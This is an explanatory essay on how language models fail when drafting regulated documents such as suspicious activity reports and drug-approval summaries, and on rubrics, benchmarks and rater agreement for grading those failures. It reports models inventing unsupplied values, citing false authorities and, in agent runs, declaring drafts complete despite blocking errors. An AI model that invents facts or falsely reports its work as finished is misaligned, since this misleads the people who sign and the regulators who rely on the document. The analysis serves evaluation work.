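# How language models fail when they draft regulated documents, and how to measure it

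## What a regulated document demands of its drafter

A regulated document must meet requirements for content, form or accuracy set by a law, regulator, court or binding standard. Drug companies write such documents to win approval for a medicine, banks to report suspected crime, government agencies to describe how a road or pipeline would affect the land around it, and lawyers to put a case before a judge. The safety data sheets that workers use to learn how to handle a chemical are also regulated documents. Some people who write these documents now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce the first draft. These models can write fluent prose in the right register within minutes, but whether the draft is acceptable depends on the statute or form that governs the document and on the evidence the author holds.

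### Three examples

A company that seeks approval for a drug must report what the drug did in laboratory and animal studies, and the nonclinical summary condenses those studies for the regulator's assessors. Its format comes from *The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* (2000), a guideline of the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which the regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on common standards. The summary covers pharmacology (the drug's effects on the body), pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and clears it) and toxicology. ICH recommends no more than 100 to 150 pages. It specifies a "comprehensive factual synopsis" and puts interpretation in a separate document, the Nonclinical Overview.

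American banks, casinos, brokers and some other financial businesses file a suspicious activity report when a customer's transactions suggest a crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Under the filing instructions from FinCEN (2026), the institution has 30 days to file from the day it first detects the facts that prompt the report. Most of the report is numbered fields for names, addresses, amounts and account details, and the last part is a written narrative for investigators.

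The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before they go ahead. The act, as published on govinfo, calls for an environmental impact statement, which is a "detailed statement by the responsible official" on the reasonably foreseeable effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *National Environmental Policy Act*, the statement must also identify irreversible commitments of resources and consider a reasonable range of alternatives, generally within two years and 150 to 300 pages.

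### Four kinds of requirement

A requirement is one checkable thing that the finished document must contain, state correctly or avoid. There are four kinds, and a draft that satisfies only three can still be useless.

Some requirements concern content that must be present. The toxicology part of a nonclinical summary covers single-dose toxicity, repeat-dose toxicity, damage to genes, cancer, reproduction and local irritation. ICH also asks for a comment on whether the studies followed Good Laboratory Practice, the quality standard for such work. For the narrative of a suspicious activity report, FinCEN names five essential elements: who, what, when, where and why. Its 2026 checklist also includes, among other things, whether each transaction was completed or only attempted, and who benefited from it.

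Other requirements concern facts, which must come from the source record and match it. The source record is the data, reports and instructions that the drafter receives. A summary may have a cancer section of the right length in the right place and still give the wrong number of tumours. ICH has authors cite tables and study numbers throughout the text so that an assessor can trace a statement to its study.

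A third group concerns rules that the drafter must apply correctly to those facts. A financial institution must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more ($2,000 for most money services businesses) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime or that the customer arranged the payments to evade a reporting rule. Cash transactions above $10,000 require a separate report, and customers who want to avoid it sometimes split their deposits. In April 2026 FinCEN clarified that deposits at or near $10,000 are not by themselves enough to require a suspicious activity report. A draft could list every deposit accurately and still go wrong by treating the amounts alone as proof of evasion.

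Regulated documents must also follow a set form. ICH arranges studies by species, from mouse and rat through rabbit and dog to primates, and within each species by route of administration, with the intended human route first. FinCEN forbids tables in the narrative, so transaction data go in a separate spreadsheet file of at most one megabyte.

Each kind of requirement takes different work to check. A script can count pages or find an empty field. Checking a fact means opening the source record, and checking how a rule was applied takes someone who understands its current version. *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*, an entry in a tracker that Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP) last updated in August 2026, records changes in requirements at half a dozen federal bodies. A language model that learned from older environmental impact statements may reproduce requirements that no longer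 apply.

### Gaps in the source record

A source record often lacks something the document has a place for, usually through no one's fault. ICH's guideline provides a place for each type of study but was not intended to dictate which studies a company must run, and several of the places carry a condition such as "if they have been performed". ICH also asks the author to point out gaps in the pharmacology data, such as the lack of an animal model. If a bank does not know who its suspect is, FinCEN allows it 30 more days to find out, after which it must file the report regardless. An environmental impact statement forecasts effects that have not happened yet, and the regulations in *NEPA Implementing Regulations Desk Reference 2024* (2024), from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, had a section headed "Incomplete or unavailable information".

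In other cases the fact exists but the drafter never received it, as when a colleague has the number in another file. The drafter should then ask for it. If nobody can supply it before the deadline, the drafter should usually leave a flagged gap, which openly marks the required item as missing. Either way, the person who signs learns that something is missing and can decide what to do about it, which they can't do if the drafter fills in a plausible value.

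Documents differ in how a drafter must flag missing information, and the suspicious activity report is unusually strict. Fields with an asterisk need an answer even when the filer has none, and FinCEN built its electronic filing system to refuse reports that leave these critical fields blank. Where the instructions allow it, the filer ticks a box marked "Unknown". This is an escape value, meaning an answer that a form accepts in place of a real one. If the filer lacks the information for a field without an asterisk, the field stays empty. The filer may not type "UNKNOWN", "NONE" or "XX" anywhere, even as an honest answer, although FinCEN once told filers to enter "N/A" or "XX" in certain fields. A few fields with an asterisk, including the filing institution's own name and taxpayer number, have no "Unknown" box, so a drafter without that information has to ask for it.

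Sometimes the record implies an answer that it doesn't state. Suppose the filer does not know the taxpayer number of the institution where the suspicious activity took place. The filer should leave the number blank and tick the box to show that it is unknown, since entering a number would mean inventing one. But the form also has a field for the type of number, which the filer should complete, because FinCEN's instructions determine the type from facts the filer probably has. For an institution with a US address, the type depends on whether it is a company or an individual.

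People filled gaps badly long before language models. FinCEN complained of filers who entered nine zeros or nine nines when they did not know a social security number, which made the record inaccurate and worthless to its users. Any reader can recognize nine zeros as filler, but would not notice an invented number that looked ordinary.

### How a language model drafts

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, often with some randomness. Training on a very large body of text sets those probabilities, and further training shifts them towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The model starts from a text called the prompt, which for a regulated document may include the user's instruction, the form or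 template, the rules and some or all of the source record.

This procedure does not mark whether a token was copied from the file or is merely likely. If the prompt contains the customer's date of birth, that date is normally the most probable text after the words "date of birth". If the prompt contains no date of birth, some dates are still more probable than others, and the model may well write one unless training or instructions favour a blank. Producing such a date is usually called hallucination, which *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) defines as "the production of fluent but unsupported or incorrect statements".

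Source records can run to thousands of pages, more than fits comfortably in a prompt. A common remedy is retrieval, in which software splits the files into passages, searches for those that seem most relevant to the task, and puts them in the prompt for the model to draft from. If the search misses a study with a bad result, the draft will probably omit it too, even if the prompt includes careful instructions to be complete.

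A newer arrangement is the agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model generates a command, such as opening a file, searching a folder or writing a paragraph to a document. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the model generates the next command. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message or the software reaches a limit on time or steps. The software around the model is called the harness, and it provides the files, tools, instructions and stopping rule. An agent can go back for a file it missed, which a single pass of retrieval cannot do, but it can also stop before the document is finished. The model generates the closing message token by token, just as it generates the draft, so a statement such as "all sections are complete" is not independent evidence about the document.

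The same model may therefore do well in one harness and badly in another. Zhou adds that behaviour can change when the provider updates the model, or when a team edits its prompt templates or retrieval, even though the product's own code looks unchanged. A measured error rate applies only to the model and set-up tested, as they were on the date of the test.

### Who answers for the text

The person or body that signs or files a regulated document is responsible for it, whoever or whatever drafted it. Environmental law already applied this rule to human drafters. The Congressional Research Service notes that a project's sponsor may draft the impact statement, but the lead federal agency remains responsible for the content.

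The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, published the warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) on 17 August 2026. The SRA reasons that AI has no separate legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. Before citing a case, they should be assured that it is genuine, that it is relevant and advances the argument, and that its citation is verifiable. Reliance on an AI tool's output is no defence when false citations reach a court. A solicitor who supervises a junior colleague may also be in breach if the colleague's false citations are submitted without adequate review. The notice applies the existing codes of conduct and creates no new duties, but solicitors who fail to have proper regard to it risk disciplinary action.

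The SRA is also concerned about client confidentiality. Solicitors should enter client information into an AI system only where contractual, technical and organisational safeguards protect it. A lawyer without such a system may have to withhold part of the file, leaving the model to draft from an incomplete source record.

Between July 2025 and July 2026 the regulator received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing, according to the Law Gazette. Some of these complaints are still under investigation, and the count doesn't give an error rate. In one case, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, a registered foreign lawyer named Kumar, already before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal over a criminal conviction, filed a defence that cited non-existent cases. When the regulator pointed out the errors, he sent a correction, again drafted with generative AI, that contained further false material.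 The tribunal struck him off and said it would have done so for the AI failures alone. AI's role in producing the errors was "not necessary" to its conclusion, because putting false material before a tribunal was misconduct in any case.

Refusing to use AI tools may not be safe either. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, contrasts the warning notice with a draft statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which suggested that a lawyer who refuses to use AI to review large volumes of documents could fall below the standard of care.

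*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a model rule, available to New York's state judges since June 2026, under which anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have carefully reviewed it. Williams, who works in the state's court system, doubts that review is enough. A reader can discover a false citation by looking it up, but nothing on the page points to an authority that the draft should have cited and did not. He argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research.

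His argument is strongest for legal briefs, where no list specifies what a good brief must cite. A nonclinical summary, however, has prescribed headings, so a reviewer with the guideline can see in minutes that the section on reproductive toxicity is missing. It takes longer to notice that the section leaves out one of four studies, because the reviewer must go back to the source record.

A signatory checks one draft at a time, but researchers who want to know how often a model fails must grade many. They rely on rubrics and model judges. A rubric is a list of criteria, written before grading, that a grader uses to score a draft. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output.

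Signatories and graders have four failures to look for. The draft may contain an invented value, meaning a specific figure, date, name or finding that the source record neither states nor implies. It may misstate a source by citing one that does not exist, crediting a real one with a claim it does not contain, or altering a fact that the record supplied. It may omit required content without any notice that it is missing. And the model may report the work as finished while the draft still has a blocking error, one that by itself makes the document unfit to file or sign.

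## How the errors have been classified

Two graders can read the same draft and report different numbers of errors because they classify errors differently. Some published schemes classify errors by what is wrong with the finished document, and others by what the drafter did wrong while producing it. None covers regulated documents in general, but together they supply most of what a general scheme would need.

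### Commission and omission

Williams divides the errors in AI-assisted legal drafting into two kinds. Errors of commission are present in the text, such as a fabricated citation, a misquoted source or a wrong account of what a court held, and a reviewer can check each of them against the record. Errors of omission are authorities or facts that the text should include but doesn't. One New York judge has called "jurisdictional slippage," such as ignoring controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division, a major problem with AI-generated filings. A filing can have this fault even if every case it cites is real and accurately quoted.

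Omissions are also harder to count. Williams contrasts briefs with technology-assisted review, in which software searches a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Because the set is fixed, a researcher can calculate the share of relevant documents that the software found. A brief has no fixed set of authorities, so a researcher must decide what it should have cited before calculating the share it missed.

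Zhou sorts the risks of language-model features in regulated software into six categories. One of them, "factual errors and omissions", covers any output that contradicts authoritative sources or leaves out facts that a competent expert would consider necessary. Combining the two may be enough for a team planning its software tests, but a signatory needs separate rates for errors and omissions, because wrong figures call for a check of what is on the page, while missing studies call for a return to the source record.

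### Sorting errors by what the drafter did

A finer scheme comes from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten fictional companies. An agent must find the right files, do the work and report its result. A model judge then grades the result against a rubric written by accountants. Accounting experts reviewed low-scoring runs and helped develop seven main categories of failure with 39 subclasses. The researchers then sampled low-scoring runs from the three best models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1, and had a model judge label 74 failures.

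| Category | Example of a failure | Number among the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The agent finds only some of the files it needs | 10 |
| Instruction following | The agent ignores the period or business segment in the request | 8 |
| Reasoning | The agent has the right information but draws a wrong conclusion | 53 |
| Tool use | The agent misreads an error that a tool returned | 0 |
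| Planning and reflection | The agent repeats the same steps and cannot finish | 3 |
| Communication and presentation | The agent does the analysis correctly but misstates the result | 0 |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the categories above | 0 |

Reasoning failures made up 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's labelled failures, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 79% of Claude Fable 5's. These shares are rough because each model had only 22 to 28 labelled failures, all from low-scoring runs. In one reasoning failure, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

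The list has no category for invented values. The researchers had also removed 24 tasks with incomplete information, in which the agent should have refused or asked a question. Models are most likely to guess on tasks like these, so the lack of invented values among the 74 failures is not evidence that these models rarely invent them.

These labels often depend on the log of the agent's steps. In a task about a law firm's accounts, Muse Spark 1.1 reported that the ledger needed no adjustment, although the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an asset. The model had never opened the addendum that authorised the firm to recover such costs. It then took a zero balance as proof that nothing needed correcting. Benchek and colleagues classify the unopened addendum as the main failure and the faulty inference as a secondary one. Someone with only the final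 answer could find the missing correction but not tell which of the two failures had caused it.

### Faults in the document and faults in the investigation

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) labels errors in the text separately from errors in the agent's investigation. The benchmark gives an agent the files of an open-source software project and either a change to the code or a reported gap in the user documentation. The agent must decide whether the documentation needs an update and, if so, write one. The researchers audited 1,267 of these updates, using the agent's log to identify errors in its investigation. An update can have several labels of each type.

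The text of 45.5% of updates left out something the reader needed to complete a task, 36.6% misdescribed how the software works, and 32.5% left out a core concept or capability. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content, such as a command that does not exist. According to the investigation labels, the agent filled a gap with a plausible assumption in 33.1% of updates, without having inspected the decisive evidence. Most of those assumptions must therefore have led to something other than fabricated content, such as a false detail about a real command or feature.

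Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this kind of error when describing Helm, a tool for installing software. It wrote that Helm 4 uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default for both installations and upgrades. The default applies to new installations, but software installed with Helm 3 keeps the older method unless the user switches. Liu and colleagues call this a technical inaccuracy because the feature exists, but accept that one could reasonably call it a hallucination.

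The distinction between problems in the document and problems in the investigation also applies to regulated documents. A signatory needs to know what is wrong with the text, and to prevent the error, a developer also needs to know how it arose. In 6.4% of updates, for example, the agent found the correct fact but then dropped or contradicted it while drafting, which a better search would not have prevented. The benchmark also marks some criteria as blocking, meaning that failing any one of them is enough to send the update back. Such a failure corresponds to a blocking error in a regulated document.

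The percentages themselves do not apply to regulated documents. No regulator prescribes what a software manual must contain, so the rubrics rest on judgments about what readers need. One label, which 19.9% of updates received, is for failing to explain who the text is for and why it matters, which a suspicious activity report is not required to do.

### How people have falsified compliance documents

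*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Deka and Sarkar, 2026) uses five mechanisms to classify thirteen failures of compliance documentation in the car industry that became public between 2012 and 2024.

- Fabrication (four cases) means that someone invented or altered test data or records. At Daihatsu a panel found 174 irregularities across 64 models, including false statements in test reports.
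- Procedural non-equivalence (five cases) means that the results were real but came from a method other than the prescribed one. Toyota submitted pedestrian-protection data from impacts at 65 degrees where the rule specified 50. The test was harsher than required and still did not comply.
- Unauthorised approval (two cases) means that the wrong person signed. Uncertified inspectors signed off Nissan's final inspections, and the company recalled about 1.21 million vehicles.
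- Upstream propagation (one case) means that customers accepted false evidence from a supplier into their own records. Kobe Steel rewrote inspection data for aluminium and copper that went to about 500 customers.
- Artefact-evidence decoupling (one case) means that the documents were consistent but the product behaved differently outside the test. Volkswagen's software ran the full emissions controls only when it detected an official test.

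A case is one disclosure by a responsible organisation, so the June 2024 announcement about Toyota, Mazda, Yamaha, Honda and Suzuki counts once. Each case gets one mechanism, the most common if it involves several, so the June 2024 case counts as procedural non-equivalence even though some of the companies had also rewritten values. A single label makes scandals easy to compare, but it would hide most of the errors in a draft that has several unrelated ones.

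Two cases from 2016 show how fabrication has been distinguished from procedural non-equivalence. Both concern the resistance a car meets as it rolls. Mitsubishi's case is classed as fabrication because its recorded values made its fuel economy look better than it was. Suzuki measured components separately instead of running the prescribed coasting test, but its own retests indicated that it had not overstated fuel economy, so its case is classed as procedural. The same distinction is useful for a language model's draft, which may get a fact wrong or may state it correctly but break a rule in doing so.

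None of the thirteen failures came to light through routine checks of the documents. Seven emerged when the company reported itself, two through regulators, two through customers or other outsiders, one through an internal complaint and one through accidents. This is limited evidence against routine checks, because a failure that a customer's inspectors catch on delivery seldom becomes public. Deka and Sarkar acknowledge this limit. They work for a company that develops software for processing compliance documents.

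People and models both state false values and depart from prescribed methods. The car-industry scheme also records the causes of each failure, including deadline pressure and intent to conceal, but neither benchmark has a comparable label. The scheme has no mechanism for missing content.

### Six errors

The four kinds of requirement in a regulated document (content, facts, rules and form) offer a way to combine these schemes. Missing content is an omission. A fact that the source record does not support is either an invented value or a misstated source. A misapplied rule is a conclusion, calculation or choice of method that the governing rule does not support, even though the draft states the underlying facts correctly. Faulty form means that the content is right but its place, format or length breaks a requirement. False completion is a separate error, in what the drafter reports about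 the document. *Parthenon Law* (2026) makes several of the same distinctions in its ten error classes for legal agents, with separate classes for missing facts, numbers and dates, use of legal rules, and form.

| Error | Benchek and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Deka and Sarkar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value | No category; nearest is reliance on the model's own knowledge without any search | Fabricated content | Fabrication, where someone made up the data |
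| Misstated source | Incorrect source attribution; final output mistake | Technical inaccuracy | Fabrication, where someone altered real data |
| Omission | Overly concise response; often the result of an incomplete search | Task-completion gap; incomplete coverage; missing prerequisites | No category |
| Misapplied rule | Reasoning failure, such as ignoring an exception | No separate category; usually falls under technical inaccuracy | Procedural non-equivalence |
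| Faulty form | Output format failure; excessively verbose response | Broken links or markup; poor scannability | No category |
| False completion | No category; nearest are overconfidence and verification failure | No category; nearest is an investigation label for checking the format but not the facts | No category; nearest is unauthorised approval |

The matches are approximate. Two of the car-industry mechanisms have no row because the drafter may have done nothing wrong. A Kobe Steel customer who accurately copied a false certificate matched the source record, and Volkswagen's paperwork was consistent with its tests, so grading a draft against its source record cannot reveal either problem. Faulty form, the least dramatic of the six, includes the excess length and repetition that expert reviewers found in AI-assisted drug-application summaries (*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency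 in Regulatory Writing*, 2025).

### Rules for hard cases

A single wrong input can make many later figures wrong. Suppose a draft gives a dose as 30 mg where the study report has 3 mg, and five later figures depend on it. The grader should count one misstated source and also record the five affected figures, because someone has to correct them all before signing. To check for other errors, the grader can restore the correct dose, recalculate, and count any figure that is still wrong as a separate error.

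A required field filled with a guess is an invented value, and the grader shouldn't count it as an omission too. It is an invented value even if the guess is right, because the drafter had no basis for it. If the source record implies the answer, as it often does for the type of taxpayer number on a suspicious activity report, the entry is correct. An escape value such as a ticked "Unknown" box is also correct if the form allows it and the record lacks the answer. If the record has the answer, the tick contradicts a supplied fact and counts as a misstated source.

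Some sections have a heading and a fluent paragraph but no substance. For example, "Reproductive toxicity was evaluated in line with applicable guidelines, and the findings were taken into account" names no species, dose or result. The grader should list the required facts and check for each one. Each missing fact is an omission. If the section correctly states that the drafter did not receive the study report, it contains a flagged gap instead.

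The grader should check the facts first to separate a misapplied rule from a misstated source. If the facts match the record but the conclusion still doesn't follow, the draft has misapplied a rule. If the draft misquotes the rule, it has misstated a source, because the rule is itself a source.

A false completion is an error in the closing message. The grader counts it in addition to the blocking error in the draft, because a reader who trusts the message may never look for the blocking error.

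### A labelled example

Suppose a bank's file shows four cash deposits by a customer, Dana Reyes, at its Elm Street branch in May 2026: $9,500 on the 4th, $9,400 on the 6th, $9,700 on the 11th and $9,600 on the 13th. On the 6th she asked the teller how much she could pay in without a report. On the 14th she tried to deposit another $9,800 but left when the teller asked for identification. The file has neither her occupation nor her telephone number. A model drafts this narrative for a suspicious activity report:

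> Between 4 and 13 May 2026, Dana Reyes, a self-employed caterer, made four cash deposits of $9,500, $9,900, $9,700 and $9,600 at the Elm Street branch. They totaled $38,700 and averaged $9,675. Her telephone number is UNKNOWN. Because each deposit was just under $10,000, the amounts alone establish that she was evading the reporting rule.

The model's closing message reports that the narrative is complete and ready to file.

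Her work as a caterer is an invented value. The second deposit is a misstated source, since the file lists $9,400. The total and the average, which should be $38,200 and $9,550, are wrong only because of that deposit, so they are affected figures and not further errors. "UNKNOWN" is accurate, but FinCEN does not let filers type it, so it is faulty form. The last sentence misapplies a rule, because under FinCEN's guidance amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report.

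The draft also leaves out the attempted deposit on the 14th and the question to the teller, and a reader without the file would not notice either omission. The question is the best evidence of evasion in the file, so the bank probably should report her, but for a reason the draft never gives. The narrative is unfit to file because it lacks that evidence and has a wrong amount, and the closing message is a false completion.

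### Overlapping categories and disagreement

These categories can overlap, and annotators may apply them differently. In Liu and colleagues' rubrics, one failure could breach several related criteria. They tried merging the criteria but sometimes lost important distinctions, so they kept the overlap. This limits how the numbers can be used. Their 36.6% for technical inaccuracy is a share of updates, each of which may have other labels, so it should not be compared with the 79% for reasoning in the accounting study, which is a share of one model's labelled failures.

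Disagreement is the more serious part of the objection. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people labelled failures in models' reasoning and agreed on 83.5% of them. Each used the label "Collapse" for about 41% of the items, so they would have agreed by chance on about 52%, and κ was 0.659. But each agreed with the study's original inspector at best slightly better than chance, with a κ of no more than 0.094.

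Agreement between raters varies widely in other studies. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), two law students labelled the same 480 model answers about Vietnamese law using nine error types, and reached a κ of 0.72 before discussing their differences. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because borderline cases were ambiguous and raters interpreted the finer categories inconsistently. Later checks gave between 0.61 and 0.79. The highest figure, 0.957, comes from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), where two raters agreed on 29 of 30 cases. The paper attributes this to categories defined by concrete, observable behaviour, though the sample is small.

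Model judges can disagree about how to classify errors even where people mostly agree. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people reached a κ of 0.906, but two model judges that labelled 600 outputs agreed on only 71.3% of them. The model judges' agreement was 90.3% for outputs with no failure and 0% for a category in which one early error spreads unnoticed through the later steps. A model judge may therefore be a poor choice for deciding whether several wrong figures are separate errors or all follow from one, such as a wrong dose.

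The accounting and documentation benchmarks have good agreement figures, but these measure agreement on whether an answer met each rubric criterion, not on which failure label to choose. In the accounting study, three experts reached a κ of 0.857 (a version of the measure for more than two raters). In the documentation study, the model judge matched a human reference on 93.9% of verdicts. The breakdowns by type of failure are therefore less certain than the overall scores.

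Invented values, misstated sources and omissions should be among the easier errors to agree on, because graders can check the draft against the source record and the list of requirements. Graders will probably disagree more about misapplied rules, since even experts can read a rule differently. Before a team relies on one grader, human or model, two people should independently label a sample of drafts and report their agreement for each of the six errors, because an average could hide a label that they cannot apply consistently.

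## Inventing values that nobody supplied

The sample report on Dana Reyes called her a self-employed caterer, although the bank's file gave no occupation. A careful drafter would have asked the bank or marked the occupation as missing. A language model can do either, but the way it generates text and the way developers train and test it can make it more likely to invent an occupation instead.

### From a gap to a figure

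Suppose the bank's template begins with slots for the customer's name and occupation, but the prompt gives only her name. The model copies the name and has no occupation to copy. In its training text, sentences like this usually name an occupation and seldom say that it is unknown, so an occupation is the most likely continuation. The rest of the file affects which occupation the model writes. Someone who deposits thousands of dollars in cash every few days is more likely to run a food business than to teach in a school, so "caterer" fits the narrative, and a reviewer may not question it for the same reason.

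Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the statistics behind this step. They compare writing a statement with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid. A model's probabilities can serve as such a judge, with likely statements counted as valid and unlikely ones as errors. If the model judges badly, it must also write errors. In the simplest case:

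err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements it misclassifies when half are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text, and is normally small after the first stage of training. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If the birthday was not in the training text, the model can judge dates no better than chance, so err_iiv is close to 1/2 and the error rate approaches 1. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A model usually can't work out a bank customer's date of birth either, unless it has been given the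 date.

The inequality doesn't make invention inevitable, since a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but might still rank it below an answer with some invented content. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore always has the higher average score, even for a nine-digit taxpayer number with one chance in a billion of being right.

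"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence target t, with one point for a correct answer and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a guess with an even chance of being right loses four points on average.

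This argument is about incentives, and the paper does not measure how much they contribute to any model's guessing. The argument still applies to models that search the source record before they write, because the same grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

### One question in three formats

A form can push a model towards an answer more strongly than a question does, because the form has a place for the answer and sometimes no place for "not known". *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured the difference. Usman, an independent researcher, wrote 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked thirteen models how people were reacting, which the models could not tell from the posts.

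Each model answered in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was a form in JSON, a text format that gives each value a named field, and every field accepted an escape value. The third was also a JSON form, but it required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote, with no escape value for any of them. Software scored the forms, counting each concrete entry as invented. A model judge scored the prose, and a second judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time (κ = 0.61).

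The table gives the percentage of answers that described a reaction nobody had supplied. Each percentage comes from 40 trials, except for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 trials for each of the two forms.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
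| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The format affected GPT-5.5 more than the other models. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, never when the form had escape values, and every time the fields were required. The 95% confidence intervals for prose (0 to 13%) and required fields (91 to 100%) are far apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

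Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent values. That is convincing for GPT-5.5 but less so for most of the others. The nine models from Gemma 4 E4B downwards in the table are open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Eight of them invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so required fields could not make them much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with a form than in prose.

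A second experiment used 20 customer support tickets whose telephone calls nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it wrote prose or when the form offered escape values, but it invented something in every form with required fields. It chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 trials and invented complaints in three. It never invented a quote, and instead filled that field with a note such as "no quote available". A fixed list has no room for such a note, so lists and other closed fields are the first place to look for inventions in a form drafted by a model like GPT-5.5. Even the note could count as faulty form on a suspicious activity report.

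Some of these inventions are milder than an invented date of birth. GPT-5.5 described one customer as frustrated because the ticket had high priority and recorded three earlier contacts. Those details are weak evidence of the customer's mood, but a grader might hesitate to say that the record does not imply frustration at all, whereas a record with a missing account number gives no clue to what the number is.

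### Refusing the form

When the form had required fields, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero because it never completed the form. In all 40 trials, it instead explained why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus 4.8 abandoned the form in 39 of 53 trials and invented a reaction in 13%. Sonnet 4.6 usually completed the form with invented content.

On the support tickets, none of the three Claude models invented anything about the customer in any format. Sonnet 4.6, which had invented crowd reactions in 90% of its forms, refused all 20 forms with required fields. When the ticket included the transcript, all three models and GPT-5.5 filled every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from general caution. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat words attributed to one person as more harmful than a summary of a crowd. The request for a verbatim quote may also have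 made the missing information more obvious. Either way, a bank could not take a model's low rate of invention on one form as evidence about another.

Usman also infers from the Claude results that a model's resistance to inventing values comes from its training, not its size. The order of the results is evidence against a simple effect of size, but three models from one company, released at different times, are too few to identify the cause.

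Refusals cause problems when software receives the output. A program that expects JSON cannot use a prose explanation, so a refusal can be mistaken for a crash. In the social media test, GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination of model and format that produced no invented values and no broken forms. On the support tickets, Opus 4.8 returned a small JSON object of its own design, with a status of insufficient data and a reason. The object did not fit the form, but software could read it.

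For a regulated document, the consequences depend on where the draft goes next. A compliance officer who finds an explanation of what is missing loses a few minutes but learns something useful. If a program passes the model's output straight to a filing system, the explanation may never reach anyone.

The experiment has other limits. Usman worked alone, wrote artificial inputs in English, and did not test any regulated forms. The command-line tools used to access the commercial models may have added their own instructions. Newer GPT and Claude models have come out since, so the percentages describe the models tested in mid-2026. The comparison between formats is more useful than any single rate, because the model and the missing information stayed the same and only the format changed.

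### Case files and everyday tasks

In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 raw case data on suspected money laundering and asked them to write the narrative of a suspicious activity report, a regulated document. The models wrote coherent drafts for simple, well-structured cases. When cases involved several suspects, overlapping crimes and long transaction histories, the models invented interactions, transactions and notes, despite instructions not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

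These trials show that the failure occurs with real case files, but not how often. The paper doesn't report how many cases the researchers tried or how many drafts contained invented values. It mentions hallucination rates above 20 to 30%, but takes that range from a general paper on hallucination, not from these reports. The models are also several generations old.

The same paper presents a system that divides the work among specialised agents, one of which checks amounts, dates and identities against the original data. Six investigators at a financial technology company gave its drafts an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper converts these scores to percentages and describes the drafts as 70% complete and the time saved as around 61%. These figures are based on the investigators' opinions and don't measure how many invented transactions remained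 after the check.

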